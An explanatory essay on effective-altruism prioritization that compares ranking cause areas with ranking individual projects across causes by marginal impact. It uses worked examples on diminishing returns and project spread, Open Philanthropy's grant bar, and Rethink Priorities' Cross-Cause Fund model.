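# Comparing individual projects across cause areas by marginal impact as AI advances

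## What does it mean to compare projects instead of causes?

People in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, usually decide where to give or work in two steps. They first pick a cause area, a broad group of problems such as global health, animal welfare or the risks from AI. Then they look within it for a project, a specific activity that someone can fund or staff, such as one distribution of bed nets or one research team. The alternative is to compare projects directly across causes.

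A donor with $5,000 could give it to a charity that buys insecticide-treated nets against malaria, a campaign that presses food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, or an AI safety team that would put it towards a researcher's salary. Davis starts from similar options in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for $3,000 to $5,000. Farmers raise and slaughter roughly ten times as many land animals each year as there are people. Work on catastrophic risks could have a larger expected effect than either malaria or farmed animal work, provided the chosen projects succeed.

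A cause-first donor first scores the three problems, commonly on importance (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how much extra resources would help). If animal welfare scores highest, the donor rules out the nets and the AI team, then uses an animal charity evaluator to find the best group in that field.

A project-first donor keeps all three options open and asks what the $5,000 would change in each. How common is malaria in the districts the extra nets would reach? Would the food companies have given up caged eggs anyway, and if so, how much later? Would the AI team hire the researcher without this gift? The answers come in different units, and putting them on one scale requires some contestable moral judgements, but the donor makes those judgements about three actual uses of the money.

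This donor wants to know marginal impact, which is the additional good done by the next dollar or worker rather than the average good done by all of them so far. A bed net charity can have an excellent record and still have little use for another $5,000 this year if the places with the most malaria already have nets. The donor also needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the gift. If a foundation would otherwise pay the AI researcher, the donor's gift frees the foundation's money for another grant, and the gift's impact is the good done by that grant.

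The timing of a project's benefits also matters, so transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is relevant even to a donor with no interest in AI safety. A bed net protects a child within months, while a campaign against cages may take many years to help animals. The arrival of such AI could therefore change the value of the campaign far more than that of the net.

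### Three kinds of prioritization

*Doing Prioritization Better* (2025), by the Worldview Investigations Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes three kinds of prioritization. Cause prioritization ranks whole cause areas. Within-cause prioritization ranks projects inside one cause area. Cross-cause prioritization ranks specific projects regardless of their cause area. The cause-first donor uses cause prioritization to choose a cause and then within-cause prioritization to choose a project, whereas the project-first donor needs cross-cause prioritization.

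Ranking causes is a smaller job than ranking projects because there are far fewer of them. It also helps guard against overlooking whole fields. Someone listing promising projects may include work on every neglected tropical disease they can think of and never consider AI. In speculative fields, the broad question can also be easier to answer, much as the climate is easier to model than next month's weather. One can estimate roughly what the world would gain by avoiding an AI catastrophe without knowing how much a given research team would contribute to avoiding it. But donors have to fund specific teams, and a cause can seem hugely important yet have few experienced organisations ready to use the money.

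Comparisons are much firmer within a single cause. Bed nets and seasonal malaria drugs protect the same people against the same disease, and researchers can measure both in cases of malaria. Two hen campaigns can be compared without settling how much a hen matters relative to a human, because that value would multiply both estimates equally. But a malaria specialist could complete a long and valuable study of nets against vaccines without learning that the money would have done more for hens.

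Cross-cause work can, at least in principle, compare projects from different cause areas. It can also give full credit to a pandemic-prevention project that both improves ordinary global health and reduces the risk of human extinction, whereas a specialist in either area would count only one of these benefits. But it has to account for every disagreement about values that the other methods hold fixed, and small changes in moral assumptions can reverse the ranking. Cause rankings also depend on moral assumptions. Anyone who ranks animal welfare above global health has taken a view on how much hens matter relative to humans, whether or not they express it as a number.

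### How the cause became the unit

GiveWell, the best-known charity evaluator in effective altruism, now concentrates on global health, but its first round of grants, in 2007, covered five causes: saving lives and fighting poverty in the developing world, and early childhood care, school education and employment assistance in the developed world. In August 2007, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was most excited about school education. By February 2008, after seeing what each option cost and how reliable it looked, he put global health first and school education last, according to GiveWell's *Don't take our breadth away* (2008).

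*Doing Prioritization Better* suggests, as a quick reading, that the movement began by looking for the most cost-effective projects within existing causes. But early evaluators had first compared causes and then settled on one. They may have settled too fast (neither animals nor AI was among the five causes), but their approach still differed greatly from the ordinary advice to pick a field you love and find the best charity in it. GiveWell's own guidance came close to that advice in telling donors there was no "right" answer about which cause to support, but it also pointed out that twelve years of schooling for one New York student cost over $100,000, while a few thousand dollars could save a life abroad.

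GiveWell's search was open to every cause but ended in global health because of the standard of proof it applied. Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, explains that GiveWell invited applications from all sorts of nonprofits and asked only for a convincing case that their work was proven, cost-effective and scalable. The convincing evidence turned out to concern particular programmes, such as handing out nets, and nearly all of those programmes were in global health and nutrition. A project-first donor who insists on randomized trials will end up in the same place, but that result would not show that projects on hens or AI do less good.

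GiveWell's research arm, GiveWell Labs, then searched more broadly for the best projects, but gave that up as well. GiveWell (2013) announced that the cause would be its basic unit, and defined a cause roughly as a set of problems whose workers tend to deal with one another and which take overlapping knowledge to evaluate. It based this decision on experience. Staff already knew the work of the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, but still had to survey the other funders in that field to get even a basic sense of it. In unfamiliar fields, their verdicts swung with each new piece of information. They had also come to think that some good projects appear only after a funder commits to a field, so a field with no projects ready for funding may still be able to use money.

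This is a strong argument for starting with causes, and it is based on the time and money that learning takes. It matters most to a large foundation that has to build expertise and find grantees for years ahead, and much less to a donor choosing among three existing projects that specialists have already examined.

GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, a large funder that still works this way. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* calls choosing causes the most important decision a philanthropist makes. The funder's staff investigate a possible cause briefly, then in more depth. If it meets their standard, they launch a fund, hire someone to lead it and commit to it for several years. Animal Charity Evaluators' *ACE Highlight* defends a similar order, arguing that an organisation's cause largely determines which programmes it runs, and therefore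 roughly how effective it can be.

Global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks (which include AI, pandemics and nuclear war) became the three standard causes. Rethink Priorities, in the 2026 announcement of a fund that divides donations among all three, attributes this partly to accident. Global health came first, and the availability of research and the cities where early members lived shaped the list more than any systematic comparison did. Funders and research teams then organised themselves around these causes, and each new specialist post made the divisions harder to change.

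### Who does which kind of work?

The 2025 classification counts staff time at ten organisations to show how effort is now divided. It measures this time in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person's full working time.

| Organisation | Within causes | Ranking causes | Across causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GovAI (AI governance research) | 32 | 0 | 0 |
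| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| EA Funds (grantmaking) | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Longview Philanthropy (donor advice) | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Global Priorities Institute (academic research) | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Ambitious Impact (charity incubator) | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Total, rounded** | **198 (89%)** | **20 (9%)** | **4 (2%)** |

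*Doing Prioritization Better* acknowledges that its method was rough. The team worked mostly from public staff lists, had short exchanges with some of the organisations, and used judgement to divide up people's time. It also defined prioritization broadly. Open Philanthropy's 59 includes about 45 people whose main job is making grants, and GovAI's 32 covers nearly all its research, though studying how AI might threaten security does not obviously involve ranking anything. These choices inflate the within-cause share, but removing GovAI lowers it only from 89% to 88%, and removing those 45 grantmakers as well lowers it to 84%.

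The treatment of 80,000 Hours is more debatable. The team had classified three of 80,000 Hours' five full-time equivalents as ranking causes, one as cross-cause work and one as within-cause work. In 2025, 80,000 Hours published *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). The organisation had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it would now put its active effort into AI and do little or no research on careers unrelated to it. In response, the team moved all five full-time equivalents to the within-cause column.

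That may overstate the change. Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) was still revising a ranked list of problems, though it mostly added AI-related ones. Restoring the old split gives 88%, 10% and 2%. The one full-time equivalent under cross-cause work consisted of comparisons by importance, neglectedness and tractability, yet by the team's own definitions that sounds like ranking causes.

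The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford affects the result far more. It supplied 15.8 of the roughly 20 full-time equivalents under ranking causes, though by the team's own description it generally did not compare named causes. It worked on foundational questions in philosophy and economics that bear on such comparisons. It closed at the end of July 2025. Without it, and with everyone else held constant, fewer than four full-time equivalents remain on ranking causes, and about 96% of the total is inside causes. The count is from early 2025, so its 9% should not be quoted as a current figure.

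Cross-cause work was nearly as concentrated. Rethink Priorities accounted for 3.3 of the 4, so the people arguing for more of this work also do most of it. Their arithmetic can be checked, and the imbalance remains after every adjustment above. But they also suggest that the movement "may well be radically misallocating" its efforts, and a staff count can't establish that, because checking hundreds of individual grants takes many people, while comparing a few dozen leading projects across causes might take only a few. Judging the allocation would require knowing the marginal impact of cross-cause work, meaning how much one more researcher doing it would improve donations. The team lists this among the questions still to investigate.

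### Where does a cause stop and a project begin?

All of this assumes that one can tell a cause from a project, but a cause can be split until it becomes a set of projects. Animal welfare divides into farmed and wild animal welfare, farmed animal welfare into areas such as plant-based meat and corporate campaigns, and corporate campaigns into campaigns against individual supermarkets. Conversely, if every cause is grouped under "welfare", all prioritization is within-cause by definition. *Why "cause area" as the unit of analysis?* had earlier questioned whether someone given a plain description of the world would divide it into cause areas at all, and noted that the term already had at least two meanings.

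This objection applies to the staff count. When Longview's leaders weigh AI against biosecurity and nuclear risk, the table records their time as ranking causes. But all three belong to global catastrophic risks, one of the three standard causes, so on the coarser division the same hours would count as within-cause work. This example involves only 0.05 of a full-time equivalent, but using a finer division throughout would move a good deal of specialist work from one column to another.

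The team replies that the two ends of the scale call for different kinds of judgement, even if no sharp line separates them. Nobody can work out the cost-effectiveness of "animals", so people judge such a broad group by general features, such as how many animals there are, how badly they fare and how little money the problem attracts. Even judgements of tractability at that level tend to be guesses about whether progress is possible in principle. A project has specific details, such as a budget, a target, a track record and other funders who might step in. As the groups get smaller, people can rely less on general features and more on these details, and at some point a cost-effectiveness estimate becomes possible.

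I think that is right about the kinds of judgement, but it leaves the percentages dependent on where one draws the lines.

The finding about cross-cause work is more robust. Comparing plant-based meat with corporate campaigns doesn't show how either compares with nuclear security, even if the two options are called "causes". Narrow rankings can sometimes be combined into a broad one. If farmed animals rank above global health, and wild animals rank above farmed animals, then wild animals rank above global health. But the comparisons must share a cause or use the same units. If one team ranks wild animals above farmed animals and another ranks AI above biosecurity, those rankings alone don't show how farmed animals compare with biosecurity.

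## Why can a good ranking of causes give the wrong answer about the next dollar?

Even if a donor has correctly ranked causes by size and promise, the next dollar may do more good outside the top one. The top cause may already have most of the money it can use well. It will also contain some weak projects, which may do much less good per dollar than the best work in a lower-ranked cause.

### The three factors as a product

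Importance, neglectedness and tractability started out as a loose checklist. A cause that did well on all three looked promising, but the checklist couldn't tell anyone how much extra neglectedness would make up for a smaller problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* deals with this by giving each factor a unit:

- Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
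- Tractability is the number of percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar brings.

Multiply the three together and the percentages cancel. What remains is good done per extra dollar, which is marginal impact.

In calculus, let V be the good that would come from solving the whole problem, and let p(R) be the fraction solved once people have spent R dollars on it. The next dollar then does V × p′(R) of good, where p′(R) is the slope of the curve at R. Multiplying and dividing by R gives:

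V × [R × p′(R)] × [1/R]

V is importance, R × p′(R) is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that this formula is just a more complicated way of writing "good per dollar". The essay is right that the middle terms would cancel no matter what they stood for, and that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody has worked on, because any spending is an infinite percentage increase. The formula is an identity, so it can't be evidence for anything. It helps only if people find the three parts easier to estimate than the whole, and if tractability stays fairly steady as money comes in.

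Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to expect that returns to spending in a field are often logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending buys roughly the same amount of progress. A field usually contains many separate problems whose costs and benefits vary enormously, and this pattern should emerge if people first solve the problems that offer the most benefit for their cost. New drugs in the United States fit it. Spending has grown exponentially while the number of approved drugs has climbed in roughly a straight line, though Cotton-Barratt allows that other things may have slowed drug discovery too. Under logarithmic returns, tractability is constant and the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/R, where R is total spending, so doubling the funding halves the value of the next dollar.

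### Two causes and $65 million

Here are two invented causes that follow this rule.

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Good from solving the whole problem | 10 billion units | 1 billion units |
| Share of the problem that 1% more money solves | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Current funding | $60 million | $5 million |
| Cost of 1% more money | $600,000 | $50,000 |
| Good from that 1% | 1 million units | 200,000 units |
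| **Good per extra dollar** | **1.67 units** | **4 units** |

The next dollar does 100/x units of good in problem A and 20/x in problem B, where x is each problem's own funding in millions of dollars. A is ten times as important as B, and at equal funding a dollar in A would do five times as much good, so A would rank first. But A has twelve times as much funding, so the next dollar does 2.4 times as much good in B.

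A single funder in charge of the whole $65 million should move money from A to B until the margins are equal, meaning the next dollar does as much good in A as in B. That happens when 100/a = 20/b, which puts about $54 million in A and $11 million in B, with the next dollar doing about 1.85 units of good in either. When the $5.8 million moves, A loses about 10 million units of good and B gains about 15 million. At least where returns diminish, an ideal allocation always has equal margins across the causes it funds, because otherwise shifting a dollar between them would do more good.

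The ranking correctly implied that A should get most of the money, but the next dollar should have gone elsewhere because A already had more than its share.

A donor who can only add new money should give to B until it has $12 million, and after that send five of every six dollars to A. Someone with $5,000 should therefore give all of it to B. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024) makes the same distinction between small and large donors. Small donors can do the most expected good by funding only their best option, while large funders usually spread their money, because their own grants lower returns and because they learn from new grants.

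The scores people use to rank causes are too coarse to show a gap like this one. 80,000 Hours adds up points for the three factors, with two points for every tenfold difference, and treats totals within three points of each other as close. B's advantage at the margin is less than one point.

### What if returns fall more slowly, or rise first?

The result in this example depends heavily on the 1/x rule. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assumes logarithmic returns by default but in 2021 modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve, on which the value of the next dollar falls as 1/x^0.375. Doubling the funding then cuts the value of the next dollar by only 23%. If a dollar still does 100 units of good in A and 20 in B when each cause has $1 million, then on this curve the next dollar at current funding does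 about 21.5 in A and 10.9 in B, which makes A the better choice instead of B.

This is a real weakness in any argument that donors should give elsewhere because a cause is big but crowded. Size and total funding don't show which cause has the higher marginal return unless the donor also knows how quickly returns fall. A donor who has measured the marginal returns directly, by looking at what each cause would do with more money, is in a much better position. If those returns are 1.67 and 4, the next dollar should go to B on either curve, and the curve affects only how much money should follow it. On the flatter curve, the funder with $65 million should build B up to about $30 million instead of $11 million.

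Some work doesn't have diminishing returns, at least at first. A half-developed vaccine, for example, protects nobody. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value" problems, because nearly all the good comes when someone completes the last step. *A cause can be too neglected* adds that an almost untouched cause has set-up costs, so its first dollar may do very little. In *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007) work out how to divide a budget when each project's returns first rise and then fall, as can happen when funding research raises its chance of success. If the budget is small enough, it should all go to one project. Splitting it evenly between two might equalise their marginal returns and still be the worst choice, since neither would get far enough to succeed.

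### Good projects in bad causes

So far each cause has had a single value for its next dollar, as if all its projects were equally good. In practice, projects within a cause often differ in value by large multiples. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each project's value follows a bell curve, conveniently describes this spread.

Suppose the median project in cause A is ten times as good as the median project in cause B, and the natural log of project value has a standard deviation of 1.5 in both. A project one standard deviation above the median is then about 4.5 times as good as the median. If we draw one project at random from each cause, the difference between their logs has a mean of ln 10, or 2.30, in A's favour and a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.12. B's project is better when the difference falls more than 2.30/2.12 = 1.09 standard deviations below its mean,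 which happens about 14% of the time. If the standard deviation within each cause is 1 instead of 1.5, B's project is better about 5% of the time.

For a donor who can't tell good projects from bad ones, the cause ranking is the best guide available. A random project from A does ten times as much good on average as a random project from B. The donor should ignore the 14% of draws in which the B project does more good, because they can't identify those draws in advance.

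A donor who can recognise good projects has more options, but fewer than one might expect from the 14%. A project in the top 6% of B beats the median project in A. But a few huge successes raise A's average to about three times its median, so a project in B has to be in roughly the top 1% to beat the expected value of a random pick from A. If the donor can judge projects in A too, A's lead grows. The best of ten projects in B beats the best of ten in A only about 3% of the time.

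So being good at spotting projects is not, on its own, a reason to leave the top cause, A. Some difference between the causes must also favour B. The donor may have worked in B for years and know its organisations but nobody in A, other funders may have already paid for A's best projects, or B's projects may vary more in value. With a log standard deviation of 2 in B and 1 in A, the best of a hundred projects in B would typically be about 138 times as good as B's median project, and the best of a hundred in A about 117 times as good as that same B median. B's best project would then be better than A's more often than not.

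Estimates of projects are also noisy. If the donor's errors are as large as the true differences between projects, a project in B that looks 100 times as good as B's median is probably only about 10 times as good, because estimates that high are usually partly due to luck. That makes it about as good as a median project in A that the donor has never looked at. The weaker the evidence about a project, the more weight the donor should give to the evidence about its cause.

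### Is a cause ranking about causes at all?

All this assumes that we can judge how good a cause is before looking at its projects. Michael Plant (2019) argues in an Oxford doctoral thesis that we mostly can't. The chapter *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?* treats causes as problems and projects as solutions. Money always pays for a particular solution, not for a problem in general.

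Plant accepts that people can sometimes reject a whole problem without studying each solution, if one judgement applies to all of them. Every solution might fail, as Plant suggests may be true of gun control in America, where every option seems to need a political reform that opponents can block. Other people might solve the problem anyway. Or the problem might be tiny, such as the loss of one rare species of beetle. Each of these judgements needs only one of the three factors.

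But ranking the problems that survive this screening requires estimating how tractable each one is, and Plant argues that the estimate has to be based on particular solutions. Since the aim is to do the most good, those should be the best solutions. "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" then means that the best known solutions to poverty are more cost-effective than the best known solutions to climate change. The ranking therefore depends on which solutions researchers know about. If they missed the best solution to a problem, the problem ranks low, people stop looking at it, and nobody discovers the mistake. Plant thinks this may partly explain why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

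The number could also come from the record of a whole field. In Cotton-Barratt's example from medicine, if spending on medical research has grown by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy has risen by six months a decade, then each 3% increase has bought about 0.6 months. This estimate doesn't require identifying any particular treatment, though it generously credits research with all of the gain. But the method needs a mature field with measurable results, so it can't guide spending on preventing an AI catastrophe. It also shows what the field's usual mix of spending achieves, and a careful donor hopes to do better. Plant's argument therefore holds for the causes where rankings are most speculative.

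Marcus Davis makes a related criticism of neglectedness in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*. Global health receives billions of dollars a year, but Davis argues that a donor can't tell from this whether a particular, little-explored health project deserves support. The Against Malaria Foundation is among the best-funded charities in effective giving, and GiveWell still recommends giving it more. Tractability has the same problem. Some policies are achievable this year in particular places and others are hopeless, yet people describe policy change, or helping wild animals, as hard in general.

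If earlier funders had any skill at choosing, they will have taken some of the best opportunities, so heavy funding is a reason to expect less from the next dollar. The better they chose, the stronger that reason is. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page argues that they often choose badly, and that it is easier to look directly at what more money would do. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme was still able to fund work on protein design that went on to win a Nobel Prize. One success doesn't show how often such searches succeed, but it does show that a heavily funded field can still contain good opportunities.

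Davis also answers people who say that causes are too different to compare. Almost everyone would rank a cause that spares millions of farmed animals a lifetime of suffering above one that gives the richest people on earth brief aesthetic pleasures, so almost everyone already compares across causes. This shows that comparison is possible, but it doesn't make comparisons reliable between options as close as the ones most donors face.

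### How Open Philanthropy compared its grants

Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has tried to put much of this into practice. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024), who was managing director there, explains how it compared grants in global health and wellbeing. The paper leaves out global catastrophic risks and most work on farmed animals.

The funder first needed a common unit for health and income. It assumed that a 1% raise is worth the same to anyone, rich or poor, and measured everything against giving $1 to a person who earns $50,000 a year. If w people each get a proportional raise of z for y years, the benefit is

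$50,000 × w × ln(1 + z) × y

A dollar for someone living on $500 a year counts as about $100 in this unit, and doubling one person's income for a year counts as about $35,000. After looking at what people pay, or say they would pay, to reduce their risk of death, the funder valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, roughly three times as much as doubling someone's income for a year.

It then set a bar, which was 1,000 in 2021, so each dollar had to produce at least $1,000 of benefit in this unit, or one year of healthy life for every $100. Staff approved a grant if they expected it to clear the bar and otherwise saved the money for something better. If they consistently failed to find good enough grants, they lowered the bar.

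This solves the problem of equalising margins, because staff can compare each grant with the same number instead of comparing every malaria grant with every tobacco grant. Money then goes to whichever causes still have grants above that number. Oehlsen gives the hypothetical example of a funder choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, and childhood cancer in the United States. Cancer killed about 7,420 people under 20 that year in all high-income countries together. Preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The funder would pay for the best malaria work first and move down the list until a dollar there saved no more lives than a dollar spent on cancer. It might end up funding both, with far more going to malaria.

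Staff can apply the bar only when they have a grant to assess. In unfamiliar fields, where they might not know what grants were possible, they used importance, neglectedness and tractability instead. Oehlsen describes these three criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, and Coefficient Giving still describes its criteria for causes that way.

Lead poisoning, Oehlsen's main example, destroys about 22 million years of healthy life worldwide each year, yet work against it in poorer countries received only $10 million to $15 million a year. That is about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. Work in Bangladesh suggests the problem is tractable. Researchers there traced much of the poisoning to a pigment that sellers used to brighten turmeric. After market testing, pressure on suppliers and government fines, the share of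 contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Open Philanthropy helped pay for early work on lead before finishing a full cost-benefit analysis.

Lead also illustrates Davis's point. 80,000 Hours puts global health spending at about $300 billion a year, at least 20,000 times what was spent on lead. Someone who scored "global health" as a single cause would have rated it as crowded and might never have considered lead.

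Oehlsen acknowledges that tractability is usually the hardest factor to assess, and that it can't separate the many causes that fall in a vague middle range. Oehlsen also says the approach may overrate small improvements and underrate work that could transform a field, such as basic science with no obvious path to results. The common unit does not extend to animals, and putting hens and people on the same scale would require moral weights. Open Philanthropy supported farm animal welfare on a separate argument. American donors give shelters and rescue groups about $431 for each animal that enters one, and farm animal groups about one cent for each animal farmed. The funder was willing to give up an ordinary amount of good for people in exchange for a possibly enormous amount for animals. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement between causes made without using the bar.

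### The case for ranking causes first

The best argument for starting with causes is that it makes the search for good projects more efficient. Suppose a donor choosing between the two lognormal causes can evaluate only twenty projects. If all twenty are in A, the best will typically be about 15 times as good as A's median. If the donor splits them evenly, the best of the ten in A will typically be only about 9.5 times as good, and the best of all twenty will come from B only about 3% of the time. One commenter on *Three levels of cause prioritisation* argues similarly that if the average project in one cause is ten times as good as the average in another, finding the exceptions in the worse cause probably takes as many resources as finding the best projects in the better one.

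The commenter allows for exceptions where one cause is easier to search or its projects vary more. A bigger worry is that the example stipulates that A is ten times as good, while real donors have to estimate that number. If Plant is right, they estimate it from the few solutions they happen to know. Evaluating some projects in B therefore tests the ranking as well as searching for a winner. A donor who thinks the true ratio could be anywhere from a hundred to one in A's favour to three to one in B's would be unwise to use all twenty evaluations on A.

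The work needed to find good projects also depends on how much others have already done. Specialists have done most of the evaluating, since nearly all the staff time in the 2025 count went into work within causes. A donor can compare their top few recommendations from each cause, which takes far less work than finding them. A foundation entering a field with no evaluators has to do the search itself.

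The next argument for choosing causes first is expertise, which was part of why GiveWell Labs did so. Katja Grace, in *Cause prioritization research*, adds that what funders learn about a cause is likely to stay useful for longer than what they learn about one charity. Grace also estimates that if $5 million of research improved 0.1% of American giving by 5% for ten years, the gain would match $150 million of extra donations. But this estimate supports research on individual projects equally well, so it isn't a reason to choose causes first.

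A list of causes also helps people notice large areas they would otherwise miss, but that is a poor reason to stop looking at the causes near the bottom. Davis describes what happens to a promising project that fits none of a funder's categories. The funder can ignore it, group it with projects it doesn't resemble, or investigate a whole new cause for its sake. All three are poor ways to treat a good idea, and a funder who judged the project on its own merits would avoid them.

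Cotton-Barratt has also proposed a compromise, which is to estimate the two levels separately and multiply them:

Project's cost-effectiveness = cause's cost-effectiveness × project's leverage

A project's leverage is how much better or worse it is than its cause as a whole. Suppose cause A is ten times as cost-effective as cause B, but the available project in A has a leverage of 2 and the one in B has 25. A's project scores 10 × 2 = 20 and B's scores 1 × 25 = 25, so B's project is slightly better.

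Estimating a cause's value separately from a project's leverage within it lets each estimate use the tools that suit it. Everyday intuition is a bad guide to how AI risk compares with malaria, so Cotton-Barratt would rely more on explicit models there. Leverage depends on factors such as the quality of the team and whether the plan makes sense, which people who have run organisations or invested in companies have some experience of judging. The split also makes it matter much less where a cause begins and ends. The Against Malaria Foundation has different leverage relative to global health than to malaria work, but the cause's value changes to match, so the product of the two stays the same.

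Plant's question arises again here, because someone still has to estimate how cost-effective the cause is as a whole. If they base that estimate on the cause's best projects without saying so, then multiply it by a high leverage for one of those projects, they count that project's quality twice. The split works only if the estimate for the cause describes typical spending, and for a young field with few results that estimate is largely guesswork.

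Cotton-Barratt recommends assessing causes first, because picking a few causes greatly reduces the number of projects to examine, while finding high-leverage projects does little to reduce the work of comparing causes. This approach suits someone who has not yet assessed any causes or projects.

### When does each method win?

*Doing Prioritization Better* suggests ranking causes when they differ a lot and the projects within each are similar, and comparing projects directly when projects differ more than causes do. The lognormal example shows that this test isn't enough. Differences between projects in the same cause account for about 63% of the total variation there (in logs), and the gap between the two causes for only 37%, yet a donor starting from scratch would still do better to choose cause A first and then search hard within it. Large differences between projects make it important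 to choose a good one, but the good projects can still be concentrated in one cause.

Ranking causes first works better when the gap between them is large and would survive a change in assumptions, and when information about individual projects is hard to get or unreliable. It also suits a funder who will spend years building up staff and grantees in whatever field it picks. The ranking should still be based on what an additional dollar would do in each cause, so a funder has to revisit it as funding shifts.

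Comparing projects within a single cause is more useful when the donor can't choose the cause. A government health department, for example, can't spend its budget on hen welfare. *Doing Prioritization Better* gives the example of a foundation or government that is committed to one cause but willing to move enormous sums to better projects within it. Improving that spending by a few percent could do more good than a perfect comparison across causes that redirects very little money.

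Direct comparison across causes is the better method when someone has already found and checked good candidates in several fields, so that comparing them takes little work. Its advantage grows when the causes are close in value or their order is in doubt, when other funders have already paid for the top cause's best work, or when the donor knows something about a particular project that other funders have missed. The donor with $5,000 who is choosing between nets, a hen campaign and an AI safety researcher meets the first of these conditions and quite possibly some of the others.

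Most searches can combine the methods. A sensible funder might screen out problems where every solution looks hopeless, as Plant suggests. It might then put most of its effort into the causes that seem best at the margin and spend a small part of its budget each year on the most promising projects from the causes it rejected. If one of those projects meets the funder's usual standard for grants, the funder has found a good grant and has a reason to doubt its ranking.

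## How can a malaria net, a hen-welfare campaign and an AI safety grant be put on one scale?

Open Philanthropy's staff could use its common unit to compare malaria grants with tobacco grants, but not to value benefits to hens or to people who might live a thousand years from now. The donor with $5,000 has to value both, and the most detailed attempt to do so is the model behind the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026. The fund pools donations and divides them among the three standard causes without fixing any cause's share in advance.

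The model's predecessor, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which Rethink Priorities released in 2023, estimated what projects in the same three causes would achieve under the user's assumptions. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* then helped users who were torn between several sets of assumptions. The 2026 model combines both functions and produces a budget. Anyone can run it with their own assumptions on the Donor Compass website, which has a short quiz and an advanced mode.

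### The model scores funds, not projects

Although its purpose is to get away from ranking causes, the model doesn't score single projects. It scores eight funds, each of which makes its own grants:

- **Global health:** GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund
- **Animal welfare:** the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and the Navigation Fund's General Farm Animal Fund and Cage-Free Fund
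- **Catastrophic risks:** Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity

Rethink Priorities scores funds instead of individual projects because many donors give through funds, the funds' staff already vet projects, and Rethink Priorities doesn't have enough people to assess a wide range of projects itself. It estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness from the projects it expects the fund to support, so evidence about projects does enter the comparison, but the score applies to the whole mix. If a fund backs one superb hen campaign and five mediocre ones, the model can't allocate money to the superb one alone. A donor who has found a particular AI safety team has to score that team separately, but can use the same steps.

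### Four steps to an allocation

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out the steps:

1. Estimate what more money would achieve through each fund, in units that suit the fund's work.
2. Define a set of worldviews, which are bundles of moral and empirical assumptions, and give each one a credence (a probability that reflects how plausible it seems).
3. Score every fund under every worldview.
4. Combine the scores into one allocation of an assumed $200 million, handing out $2 million at a time.

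The units in step 1 differ by cause. Estimates for health funds are in years of life saved, years of disability averted and doublings of one person's income for a year. Estimates for animal funds are in years of suffering averted, separately for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates. Estimates for catastrophic risks are in expected years of human life saved by preventing a catastrophe.

These estimates should be marginal, but marginal figures are hard to find. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, which describes the fund's first grants, the researcher Laura Duffy explained the figure for cage-free hen campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that The Humane League, which runs such campaigns, helps 11 hens per dollar, with a range of 2 to 44. The Humane League's own report gave 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. Duffy multiplied the report's figure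 by 6 to 15, assuming that campaigns, by bringing reforms forward, help more hens than the report counted, and then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did on average. Weighting the two sources equally gave 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the model, pointed out that the Animal Charity Evaluators figure is also an average and that Duffy had not reduced it. Duffy agreed that the marginal figure is the one that matters, but said the best estimates the team could find were averages of past spending. Applying the full 70% cut to both sources would roughly halve the estimate, to about 5 hens per dollar. That is a large change, but the disagreements over moral assumptions that come later make a much larger difference.

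Each fund also has a curve that shows how quickly its returns fall. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes the curve as a multiplier, so at 0.5 the next dollar does half as much good as the first. After allocating each $2 million, the model lowers the scores of the funds that received it, which moves the budget towards equal marginal returns.

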